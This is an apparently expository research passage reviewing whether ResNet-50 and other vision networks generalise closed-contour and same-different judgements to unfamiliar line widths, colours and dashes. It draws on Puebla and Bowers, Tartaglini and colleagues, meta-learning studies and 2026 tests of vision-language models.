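All three explanations predict success on the trained styles, so that result does not distinguish between them. Success on a held-out style would be more informative, but it would not prove that the network had learned closure, because a network that detected line ends on short edges in any colour or width could also succeed.

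Under the filter explanation, whether training on more styles closes the gap depends on where the held-out style lies relative to the trained ones. The following calculation is idealised and not a published result. It uses two cosine filters, 5 and 7 pixels wide, centred on a line with contrast c, and assumes training lines 2 and 4 pixels wide.

| Line width | Response of the 5-pixel filter | Response of the 7-pixel filter |
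|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels (trained) | 1.51c | 1.74c |
| 4 pixels (trained) | 0.94c | 2.17c |
| 3 pixels (held out) | 1.51c | 2.17c |
| 6 pixels (held out) | 0 | 0.97c |

When a line is 3 pixels wide, the 5-pixel and 7-pixel filters both give responses within the range that the training lines covered. When it is 6 pixels wide, the 5-pixel filter gives no response and the 7-pixel filter gives about half its usual response. A fair test of augmentation therefore needs held-out widths both inside and outside the trained range.

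The training set might need very few shades of grey. If the experimenters rescale each drawing separately, they remove differences in contrast, so training on black and white lines would cover every shade. Other colours are harder to cover because a red line can be brighter than a grey background in the red channel but darker in the green and blue channels.

Training on dashes would change the task. The network would have to learn that gaps of 4 to 8 pixels do not open a contour but gaps of 20 pixels or more do. The labels would not specify how to treat a 12-pixel gap.

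### One distortion does not prepare a network for another

Earlier work on photographs addressed the first two questions. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 from random weights to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "chair". They distorted the photographs, for example by blurring them, rotating them or adding visual noise. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin. Their performance on other distortions sometimes improved slightly and sometimes got worse.

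Two of the distortions, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, look very similar to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel's brightness, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on every distortion in the experiment except one of the two types of noise. These networks did well on the distortions they had trained on. On the noise left out of training, they scored only 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

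Training on one type of noise makes a network robust to that type but helps little with types it hasn't seen. Training on more line styles may generalize better, because a new line width changes only the pixels near the lines, whereas noise changes every pixel. A new width can also fall between two widths the network was trained on.

The same study found, however, that three networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people on greyscale or opponent-colour photographs. Those networks had learned each category from examples in many colours, whereas ResNet-50 had no such examples of open and closed contours.

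### Photographs behind the lines

Funke and colleagues report no training run with varied line styles. Apart from mirroring the drawings, they varied only the background, placing an ImageNet photograph behind each drawing at a random contrast between 0 (plain grey) and 1 (the original photograph). They thought a network forced to separate lines from clutter might become more robust. They tested the trained network at six contrast levels on each test set.

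The paper reports that generalisation "varied for some data sets" compared with the network trained on plain grey. The individual scores appear only in a figure, and the text reports no general improvement and does not specify which line styles had higher or lower scores.

This training probably wouldn't help much with white or thick lines. A black line over a photograph stands out against a bright sky and disappears in a shadow, so the contrast between the line and its surroundings varied across the training images. If early filters were the problem, this variation might help the network with faint lines. But the line was never brighter than its surroundings and was always 2.5 pixels wide, so the training didn't cover reversed contrast or new widths.

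### Two shapes drawn in nine new ways

The most thorough test of varied training uses the same-different task. In a 2022 Journal of Vision article, Puebla and Bowers started from the first of the 23 visual puzzles on which Funke and colleagues had also tested ResNet-50. Each image in that puzzle shows two outlined shapes. Puebla and Bowers wrote programs for nine new image sets that follow the same rule.

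They trained ResNet-50 on 28,000 images from the original puzzle, which have thin black outlines on white. They trained only the newly added layers for the first five passes, then the whole network for the next ten. They repeated this ten times for each type of network, so chance differences between runs affect their averages less than they affect the closed-contour results. The table gives the AUC of the best ResNet-50 version on 5,600 images from each new set, without further training.

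| Image set | What the images show | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Irregular polygons | 0.8 or above |
| Regular | Regular polygons | 0.8 or above |
| Open | Irregular polygons with one side missing | 0.8 or above |
| Wider line | Irregular polygons with lines 2 pixels wide instead of 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Scrambled | Regular polygons; in "different" pairs, one shape is a cut-up copy of the other | 0.7 to 0.8 |
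| Random colour | Irregular polygons in one random line colour per image | 0.7 or below |
| Filled | Irregular polygons filled with black | 0.7 or below |
| Lines | Bent lines; in "different" pairs, one is reversed | 0.7 or below |
| Arrows | Arrows with one or two heads; in "different" pairs, the heads are reversed | 0.7 or below |

The wider-line and random-colour sets use the same polygons as the irregular set, on which the network did well. The lower scores on these two sets must therefore come from the line style.

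The drop for wider lines is moderate. Puebla and Bowers call an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 "acceptable". If the outputs for the two classes follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUC in that range corresponds to an accuracy of about 64% to 72% at the best threshold. *Same or Different?*, a Nautilus magazine article on this research, overstates the drop for the best of the four versions that Puebla and Bowers trained. It says that widening the lines from one pixel to two often took a network from near perfect to barely above chance, which may be true of the weaker versions.

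The score for random colours is harder to interpret because the colour changes from image to image. A coloured line on white usually has less contrast than a black one, and if contrast shifts the network's output, each colour would need its own threshold. Suppose a test has one "same" and one "different" image in each of two colours, with outputs of 4 and 2 in dark blue and 1 and −1 in pale yellow. The network ranks the images perfectly within each colour. When the colours are pooled, however, the "same" image has the higher output in only three of the four comparisons, because the yellow "same" image falls below the blue "different" one, and the AUC drops to 0.75. Calculating the AUC separately for similar colours would show how much of the drop comes from this effect.

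Pretraining the network on hand-drawn sketches instead of photographs made no large difference, which is surprising if unfamiliarity with line drawings was the main problem. ResNet-152, a deeper version of the network, did significantly better than ResNet-50 on wider lines and filled shapes.

Puebla and Bowers also tested a relation network, which other researchers had designed for judging relations. It passes the features from every pair of positions in ResNet-50's feature maps through a small network and adds up the results. After training on the original images alone, the better version scored 0.8 or above on wider lines but 0.7 or below on random colours.

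### Leaving one image set out

In their second simulation, Puebla and Bowers trained on the original images and eight of the nine new sets, tested on the ninth, and repeated this for each new set. Whether this directly tests held-out line styles depends on which styles the other sets contained.

Only one of the ten sets varied colour, so when Puebla and Bowers held it out, every training image had black lines or black shapes on white. The test therefore shows whether training on more shapes helps a network with coloured lines. It cannot show whether training on some colours, as in colour augmentation, helps with others.

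When the wider lines were held out, the training images still included both 1-pixel outlines and solid black shapes, so a 2-pixel line fell between two familiar extremes. In the conference version of this work, *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2021), ResNet-50's AUC on the wider lines rose above 0.8. Puebla and Bowers attribute the gain to the similarity between wider lines and filled shapes, since AUC on the filled set also improved. AUC rose less on the random-colour set, which they note resembled no other set.

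A network that compares images only by their pixels would behave like this, but so would a network that has learned a sound rule but has filters poorly matched to the test images. Training on solid shapes would produce coarse filters that also respond to a 2-pixel line, while training on black images would not prepare the filters for colour.

The relation network's result doesn't fit either account well. After the leave-one-out training, it scored 0.8 or above on random colours, up from 0.7 or below, though it had never seen a coloured line. One possible reason is that outlines of different widths and solid shapes produce responses of very different strengths. A network that learns to ignore those differences might also handle the weaker responses from coloured lines. That doesn't explain why ResNet-152, trained on the same images, still scored 0.7 or below.

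### Showing a style without giving the answer

The third simulation is the most informative about filters, although Puebla and Bowers did not design it for that purpose. They added a second task, in which the network had to classify whether the lower shape lay to the right or left of the upper one. They trained the network on this task with images from all ten sets, but on the same-different task with only the original set.

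The training procedure minimised the total

L = Σ (w₁ · E₁ + w₂ · E₂)

over the images in each batch. E₁ is the error on the same-different question and E₂ the error on the left-right question. The weight w₂ was always 1, while w₁ was 1 for original images and 0 for all others. Coloured and wider lines could therefore change the network only through the left-right question. In a fourth simulation, the network also learned the same-different answers for every set except the one it would face in the test.

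The table shows ResNet-50's results on the two line styles in the 2021 paper, which reports them in more detail than the later article.

| Same-different training | Left-right training | AUC, 2-pixel lines | AUC, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | None | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.7 or below |
| All sets except the tested one | None | Above 0.8 | Smaller gain |
| Original set | All sets | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
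| All sets except the tested one | All sets | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 |

In the third row, the network learned to tell whether shapes were the same only from black outlines, and it learned to judge left-right position from coloured shapes. It could then compare coloured shapes too. The filter explanation predicts this result, because the left-right task forces the early layers to respond to coloured lines, and the later layers can then apply what they learned from black ones. If same-different training had produced only features tied to black lines, it would be harder to explain why training on position helped so much.

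Part of the gain could come from batch normalisation. If the network stored its means and standard deviations in the usual way, they would reflect all ten sets instead of only black outlines, and this alone might restore weak responses to coloured lines.

A variant of the simulation suggests that normalisation is only part of the explanation. Puebla and Bowers replaced the left-right question with the question of which of the ten sets an image came from. The network received the same images, but its same-different scores were worse than before. A network needs colour and line width to recognise an image set but can ignore them when locating a shape. The effect of the additional question therefore seems to depend on which features it rewards the network for ignoring, although Puebla and Bowers did not test this directly.

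These styles were not strictly held out, since the network saw examples of each one in training. Puebla and Bowers note that the method requires showing the network every unfamiliar kind of image in advance. They also argue that if the network had learned the relation itself, varied training should have helped evenly across the sets, yet ResNet-50 scored poorly on the bent lines even in the fourth simulation.

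That argument is stronger for shape than for line style. In the sets with bent lines and arrows, the two shapes in a "different" pair have the same parts, arranged in reverse. A network that mostly detects which parts are present would confuse them, however well it handled colour and width.

### New shapes after the richest training

Puebla and Bowers's fifth simulation came closest to answering the third question, about any drawing. They trained networks on all ten image sets and both tasks, then tested them on four new sets. One network handled all ten trained sets, including those with wider and coloured lines, so training on these styles did fix the failures on them.

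The new sets showed pairs of rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The networks were almost perfect on the left-right question, but on the same-different question they reached an AUC of only 0.7 to 0.8 for rectangles and 0.7 or below for the rest. They typically erred by classifying different shapes as the same. The connected squares were the bent lines from training with one horizontal line added, and that line made the outputs for "same" and "different" pairs overlap far more.

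The networks clearly had not learned a rule that holds for any pair of shapes. However, some of the new pairs were also inherently hard. Two straight lines counted as different if their lengths differed by as little as 4 pixels, so the correct answer for a 60-pixel line next to a 64-pixel one was "different". Puebla and Bowers report no human scores for these images.

The fifth simulation also provides little evidence about line style, because the new sets changed the shapes. ResNet-50 showed almost the opposite pattern in the closed-contour experiment, where it handled most new shapes but failed on new lines. Neither experiment trained a network on many line styles and then tested it on a different one.

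To make the comparison easier for the network, the last simulation used a Siamese network, in which two copies of ResNet with identical weights each receive one of the shapes and further layers compare the results. Puebla and Bowers first trained it only on irregular polygons with thin black lines. The ResNet-50 version was weak on scrambled shapes and bent lines and acceptable on arrows, but Puebla and Bowers report no such trouble with wider or coloured lines. The ResNet-152 version also did poorly on random colours. After training on all nine sets that Puebla and Bowers had added to the original puzzle, the Siamese networks scored 0.8 or above on connected squares, compared with 0.7 or below for the ordinary networks. The Siamese networks were still not perfect on the new shapes.

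The Siamese results also suggest caution in applying these findings to closed contours. In the same-different task, both shapes in an image have the same line style. If an unfamiliar colour distorts the network's response to each shape in the same way, identical shapes still produce nearly identical responses and can still be compared. A closed contour has no second shape to compare it with, so the same distortion could cause more errors. Varied training might then help less with closure than it did with the same-different task.

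### More styles or more drawings

Recent work suggests that the number of styles in training may matter more than the number of images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50 from random weights to name two properties of an image, such as shape and colour. Each property had n values, and each value appeared in only k combinations during training. For example, with ten shapes, ten colours and k = 2, the network would train on 20 of the 100 combinations and be tested on the other 80.

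Adding more images of the same combinations did not help with the unseen ones. Adding more values and more combinations did. With enough variety, the network came to represent an image approximately as a sum,

u(shape, colour) = u(shape) + u(colour)

where each u is a list of numbers inside the network. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representation has exactly this form, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the rest.

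The formula does not fit ResNet-50's results on closed contours. If the network had represented each drawing as a closure part plus a line-style part, a new style would have shifted its output by the same amount for every drawing, and the threshold search would have corrected the shift. Instead, accuracy on new widths and colours stayed near chance. This agrees with the finding of Uselis and colleagues that the additive form emerges only with highly varied training.

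With 14,000 training drawings in total, their results favour 140 drawings in each of 100 styles over 14,000 in one style. But their test used new combinations of values the network had already seen. A held-out line width is a new value, which their proof doesn't cover. They also chose the training stage that did best on the test images, which favours the network.

The benefit of more varied training may also depend on which property varies. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compares many architectures on several image collections and finds that almost none handles new combinations of shape and size properly. This result calls for caution in experiments that vary line width by enlarging whole drawings, because enlarging also changes the size of the shapes.

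### Strokes in charts and handwriting

Networks that read charts show a pattern similar to the closed-contour result. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts*, trained networks to estimate the ratio between the lengths of two marked bars. On simple black-and-white charts, their best ResNet-152 had a typical error of about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 for people. (These figures convert the logarithmic scores they report.)

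When properties of more realistic charts, such as stroke width, title position and background colour, changed after training, the networks could quickly fall below human accuracy, even if the change had nothing to do with the bars in question. People were affected mainly by the bars' lengths.

Besides trying more varied images, Cui and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced their networks' answers and found that the networks rarely relied on the marked bars. Giving the networks the location of those bars improved generalisation, although the networks still did not rely on bar length alone. For closed contours, the equivalent would be to mark the main contour during training, which might discourage a network from using irrelevant details elsewhere in the drawing.

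*Handwriting Trajectory Recovery with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares methods that reconstruct the path of a pen from an image of the finished writing. After training with strokes 1, 2 and 3 pixels wide, all the methods still did worse as the strokes got wider. Including a style in training therefore doesn't always make it as easy as the others. In handwriting, thick strokes are harder because they obscure the places where lines meet or cross. Closed-contour drawings keep most lines at least 10 pixels apart, so moderately thicker lines should cause less confusion there.

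Changing the training method without changing the images seems less promising, at least for letters. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026) compares a modified training method with a standard one under ten kinds of image change. The modified method had its largest gain in accuracy on thickened strokes and was slightly less accurate than the standard one on thinned strokes, but none of the ten differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

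### Is more data likely to be enough?

Puebla doubts that training on more line styles would close the gap. He told Nautilus that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the same-different problem by themselves, though they "might be part of the solution if you add something else". Firestone, who had warned against treating every machine failure as a lack of competence, agreed that more data or cleverer training would not give the networks the missing ability.

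Funke accepted that the networks in Puebla and Bowers' study had not generalised the concept, but she recommended "being very careful" about claims that deep convolutional networks in general cannot learn it. Adam Santoro of DeepMind, who helped develop the relation network, took a similar view and cited mathematical proofs that neural networks can approximate any function. Those proofs are of limited practical use because they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

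The evidence on line style favours Funke's caution. With the right training, the scores of Puebla and Bowers' networks on wider and coloured lines rose from mediocre to above 0.9, and no simulation tried the most direct remedy, training on many colours and testing on others. Later studies also obtained broader same-different generalisation by changing the pretraining, as in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), or by using meta-learning, which trains a network across many small tasks, as in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025). However, Puebla and Bowers' networks remained poor at some new shapes after every kind of training tested, which supports Puebla's doubt about the relation itself.

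## Whether other models and training methods show the same failure

ResNet-50's trouble with new line styles could come from its convolutional architecture, its pretraining on ImageNet, or how it was trained on the task. Separating these causes requires changing one while keeping the others fixed. Researchers have done this for the same-different task but not for closed contours, so most of the evidence comes from networks that compare two shapes.

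### Changing the pretraining and the architecture

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, which first appeared in 2023, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, here 16 pixels wide, and describes each patch with a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called self-attention updates each patch's numbers using those of all the other patches, however far away. ResNet-50 can relate distant parts of an image only in its deeper layers.

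Both networks started from random weights, ImageNet pretraining or CLIP pretraining. CLIP trains a network on 400 million captioned images to give each image an output close to that of its own caption.

Tartaglini and colleagues then trained all the weights on the same-different task with 6,400 images, each showing two closed squiggles in black outline on white. Afterwards the networks faced pairs of handwritten characters, pairs of coloured and textured shapes, and pairs of photographed objects, with no further training. The table gives median accuracy over five runs. (The averages in the first four rows are a calculation from the published scores.)

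| Network | Pretraining | New squiggles | Average on the three other image sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 84.8% | 59.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 95.4% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 97.7% | 83.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 99.6% | 97.8% |

With ImageNet pretraining, replacing ResNet-50 with the transformer raised the average on unfamiliar images by only 1.4 points. Switching from ImageNet to CLIP pretraining raised it by 24 points for ResNet-50 and by more than 36 for the transformer. A transformer is therefore neither necessary for fairly broad generalisation nor enough to ensure it. Architecture still mattered with CLIP pretraining, where the transformer scored 14 points higher than ResNet-50.

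The transformer is also almost four times the size of ResNet-50, so Tartaglini and colleagues added a large convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and a small transformer (DeiT-S), both pretrained on versions of ImageNet. After training on squiggles, the two models averaged about 54% and 56% on the other image sets. Small size therefore does not explain the ImageNet networks' failure.

It is less clear why CLIP training helped. Its dataset is far larger and more varied than ImageNet, and its captions can contain phrases such as "two of", which ImageNet's category labels never do. Tartaglini and colleagues mention all three differences as possible reasons, but their experiments do not separate them.

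A badly placed threshold partly explains some of the low scores in the study. A CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 that had learned the task from photographs classified only 50.1% of squiggle pairs correctly, yet its AUC was 0.83. If its outputs for the two classes follow bell curves of equal spread, a better threshold would raise its accuracy to about 75%.

### Wider and coloured lines

The most useful test for line style uses the nine image sets that Puebla and Bowers made in 2022. Tartaglini and colleagues tested the CLIP-pretrained transformer trained on squiggles on all nine. Its AUC was perfect or nearly perfect on seven, including the sets with wider lines and with random colours. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 trained on the same squiggles generalised poorly, as in the original study.

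The transformer learned the task from black outlines and applied it straight away to outlines in other colours, so fine-tuning on black outlines does not necessarily limit a network to them.

The width result is less impressive than it sounds, because the "wider" test lines may not have been wider than the training lines. The squiggle program draws lines 1 pixel thick, but Tartaglini and colleagues thickened them to 3 pixels because they were hard to see. The "wider" test lines are 2 pixels thick, or 3.5 if the test images were enlarged from 128 to 224 pixels, the image sizes in the two teams' studies. With or without enlargement, the ordinary 1-pixel test outlines differ more from the training width, and the transformer handled those too. It also handled solid black shapes, the closest thing in the test to a very thick line.

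The transformer failed on the bent lines and the arrows. In a "different" pair of bent lines, one shape is the mirror image of the other, and the transformer classified every such pair as the same. To check whether mirroring was the problem, the experimenters made new "different" pairs by flipping a copy of one shape. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles, and from about 97% to 52% on characters and photographs. Pretraining often includes mirrored copies of images, which may have taught the network to ignore mirroring. The failure on arrows is less well understood, but the parts of some arrows were closer together than anything in the training images.

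Colour may have caused so little trouble because CLIP pretraining produced early layers that respond to many kinds of line, and fine-tuning left them mostly intact. This explanation from filters is plausible, but ImageNet photographs also contain many colours, and pretraining on them did not protect ResNet-50. The CLIP transformer generalised only after Tartaglini and colleagues trained all its weights. When they froze it and trained only a linear classifier on squiggles, the classifier reached 81.9% on new squiggles and 51% to 56% on the other image sets.

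Even then, results varied between runs that differed only in the order of the training images. One of the five runs did much worse than the rest on all three of the other image sets. With a CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters, two of the five did much worse.

The training images also mattered. The same transformer scored 50.0% on squiggles after learning the task from photographs or from coloured shapes. After training on coloured shapes, it answered "same" for 89% of pairs that shared a colour and texture but had different outlines, compared with 2% after training on shapes filled with uniform grey. CLIP pretraining did not make the transformer compare outlines when an easier comparison was available.

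### A dispute over thirteen image sets

In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) doubt that the CLIP-pretrained transformer learned a general relation. They trained it ten times on 28,000 images and tested it on the nine image sets plus the four harder ones from their 2022 study (rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles). It did not reach high accuracy on seven of the thirteen sets. Its average accuracy was 72.7%, not far above the 68.9% of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50.

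That average could hide a sharp split between the sets. For example, scores of 99% on six sets and 50% on the other seven would average 72.6%.

Tartaglini and colleagues report similar results for the four extra sets. Their transformer classified more than 99.9% of those images as "same". Its AUC was slightly above chance on rectangles and straight lines, at chance on connected squares, and well above chance on connected circles. Together with the bent lines and arrows, that makes six failures out of thirteen, compared with seven for Puebla and Bowers, and the two teams disagree more about how to describe the results than about the results themselves.

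Tartaglini and colleagues argue that the transformer makes a fuzzy comparison, classifying two objects as the same if its internal descriptions of them are similar enough. A similarity threshold learned on squiggles is then too low to separate two rectangles that differ only slightly in height. They found that AUC was much lower on the sets where the descriptions of different objects were highly similar. Puebla and Bowers hold that a network that depends on such details of appearance has not learned the same-different relation, because the relation should hold whatever the objects look like.

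Puebla and Bowers make the stronger argument about the word "abstract". The dispute matters less for line style, because none of the six failures that Tartaglini and colleagues found came from a new line width or colour.

### Networks that pick out objects first

Puebla and Bowers were mainly interested in object-centric networks, which are designed to separate an image into objects before comparing them. One common method, slot attention, gives the network a fixed number of "slots" that compete to account for different parts of the image. Other designs move a window of attention around the image and store information from each location.

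They also used match-to-sample, a task in which the network must choose which of two shapes is identical to a third shown above them. This is easier because overall similarity is enough to pick the right shape. The table gives Puebla and Bowers's average accuracies on the thirteen unfamiliar image sets. All the networks had reached about 99% on the kind of image they trained on.

| Network | How it handles objects | Match-to-sample | Same-different |
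|---|---|---|---|
| GAMR | Moves attention around and stores what it finds in a memory | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| OCRA | Takes a series of glimpses | 86.4% | 75.9% |
| OCRAbs | Slots, plus a step that computes relations between them | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with CLIP | No special mechanism | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| ResNet-50 with ImageNet | No special mechanism | 65.1% | 68.9% |
| RViT | A transformer that processes its own output several times | 81.7% | 67.5% |
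| SA-RN | Slots, plus a relation network | 81.7% | 67.2% |

Object-centric designs helped considerably with matching but only sometimes with same-different judgements. In the same-different task, ResNet-50 scored above 90% only on irregular polygons and polygons with a side missing, so it again fell short on wider and coloured lines. GAMR had the best average but did worst on solid black shapes, which the CLIP-pretrained transformer handled well. Even with an object-centric design, a network's performance evidently still depends on how the objects are drawn.

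The failures do not seem to come from losing sight of the objects. Puebla and Bowers mapped which pixels influenced each answer, and for most of the object-centric networks these were mainly the pixels of the shapes themselves, even in unfamiliar image sets. The networks found the shapes and then misjudged them. (One of these designs avoids the colour problem by being blind to it. Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, left OCRA out of the random-colour test because it accepts only greyscale images.)

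ESBN, a network that receives the two shapes as separate images, could not learn the task when the shapes appeared at random positions. When each shape was centred in its image, the network learned quickly and then generalised perfectly to every unfamiliar set, including those with new line widths and colours. Puebla and Bowers then showed it pairs of identical noise images, inverting pixels in one image of each pair. Inverting a single pixel was enough to change its answer from "same" to "different". Training had also left its image-processing layers unchanged.

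ESBN was checking whether two images were identical, which works in any line style and requires no knowledge of shape. A network can therefore handle new line styles perfectly without having learned a relation. The closed-contour task has no equivalent shortcut.

### Dotted outlines

None of the thirteen sets contains dashed lines. The closest evidence comes from *MindSet*, a collection of image sets based on psychology experiments. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) used it to test fifteen networks, including ResNets, newer convolutional networks and vision transformers, some of them trained on large collections of captioned images. In one test, the networks had to name objects in line drawings with dotted contours.

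People score above 90% on this kind of image. The networks did not come close, even though an answer counted as correct if it was among a network's top five. So trouble with broken outlines is not limited to ResNet-50 or to ImageNet pretraining.

It is unclear how much of the failure comes from the dots. These networks had learned to name objects in images that were mostly photographs, so they were unfamiliar with drawings as well as with dotted lines. The collection also includes solid versions of the drawings. Fine-tuning a network on those and testing it on the dotted ones would be much closer to the closed-contour experiment.

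### Teaching a network to adapt

The remaining possibility is that the architecture is adequate and ordinary training is at fault. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), Gupta, Rane and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on the squiggles and the nine image sets in two ways, using exactly the same images. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the total error over all the image sets,

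Σ Lₜ(θ)

where Lₜ is the error on image set t. The alternative was a form of meta-learning called MAML, which minimises

Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

The expression in brackets is the weights after one small training step on image set t, where α is the step size. MAML therefore searches for starting weights that lead to good answers on any one set after a little training on that set.

In an invented example with a single weight θ, suppose black drawings need θ = 0, white drawings need θ = 3, and the error is the squared distance from the value needed. Ordinary training settles on 1.5, which leaves an error of 2.25 for both colours. With α = 0.5, one practice step from any starting point reaches the right value, so the error after practice is zero for both.

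In the study, each practice step gave the network 4 to 10 labelled images from one set, then three others from that set to classify. After ordinary training, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers averaged almost exactly 50% over ten runs, even on new images of the kinds they had trained on. Exceptions included the two-layer network's 99% on the scrambled shapes and 80% on the bent lines. After meta-learning, the six-layer network was nearly perfect on all ten sets, while the two-layer one stayed at chance on most of them.

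Gupta and colleagues then left one image set out of training at a time. The six-layer network scored about 95% or more on every held-out set except the arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes. The high scores included the sets with wider lines and random colours. The colour result is surprising because the other nine sets are all black on white.

The study doesn't show whether the meta-learned network recognised the relation in a new colour or learned the new colour during testing. In MAML's usual form, which the study appears to follow, the network also takes a practice step on the held-out set before it answers, so it would have seen up to ten coloured examples with the correct answers. The study gives no scores without this step. With this practice, the network is more like the people in the closed-contour experiment, who practised on each new line colour, than like ResNet-50.

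The comparison with ordinary training also needs some care. Most of the ordinarily trained networks had learned nothing useful about any of the ten sets, so they had not mastered one kind of image and then failed on another. Similarly, the randomly initialised ResNet-50 that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on squiggles stayed at 49.8%. Meta-learning enabled small networks to learn the task without any pretraining, but it is still unclear whether it would help a network that already scores 99.95% in one line style. Meta-learning also needs several kinds of image to train on, so it is partly a form of varied training.

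### Vision-language models in 2026

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. These models were trained on an enormous range of drawings, and outsiders cannot restrict that training to thin black lines. Tests can therefore show whether the models handle different styles, but not whether they could generalise from one style to another.

*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) reports the most direct test of line width, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low reasoning setting. Most of the drawings were grids of numbered circles joined by straight lines, with some lines missing. The model had to list which circles were connected and then answer a counting question. Liu also redrew the same images in other styles.

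| Style | Structure written down without error | Correct count when the model wrote a program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 92% |
| Lines 1 pixel thick, smaller circles | 98% | 98% |
| Lines 8 pixels thick | 92% | 93% |
| 60% of the size, on a grey background | 92% | 93% |

The model's performance showed no sign of collapse. Thin lines improved it, and the difference is too large to be chance. The smaller circles may account for some of the improvement, because they leave more of each line visible. The model's errors depended strongly on line direction and little on style. In the original drawings, it missed 58 of 3,997 horizontal lines and none of the 3,802 vertical ones.

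Some of the other images were closer to the closed-contour task. They showed black cells on a grid, including hollow squares, and for one question Gemini had to subtract the number of enclosed white holes from the number of separate black pieces. It answered correctly for all 40 images in every style, but it first copied out the grid cell by cell, which turns a question about enclosure into arithmetic.

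Colours and dashes have had less attention. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 8B, a fairly small open model, on diagrams with solid or dashed arrows in eight colours. The model named an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%, and it was also good at telling solid from dashed. But it scored 53.9% on an arrow's direction and 55.9% on whether a path of several arrows led from one point to another, where guessing would give 50% on both.

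Qwen3-VL could describe the line style but could not reliably follow the lines, which is nearly the reverse of what one might expect from the closed-contour experiment. The study does not report accuracy on paths separately for each colour or dash pattern, so it cannot show whether some styles made the task harder. *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models*, a 2025 benchmark, has suitable material for such a comparison, including diagrams in chalk on a blackboard, in neon colours and on lined paper. However, its example answers come from models of 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3.

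Yoshida and colleagues also used linear classifiers to examine Qwen3-VL's internal responses, a method that could show where ResNet-50 loses information about closure. The classifiers could read an arrow's direction from these responses even though the model's answers were close to chance. However, some of the first classifiers scored almost perfectly by using only the colours in a patch, without finding the right arrow. The classifiers stopped relying on this shortcut only after the team added diagrams in which the arrow in question was missing.
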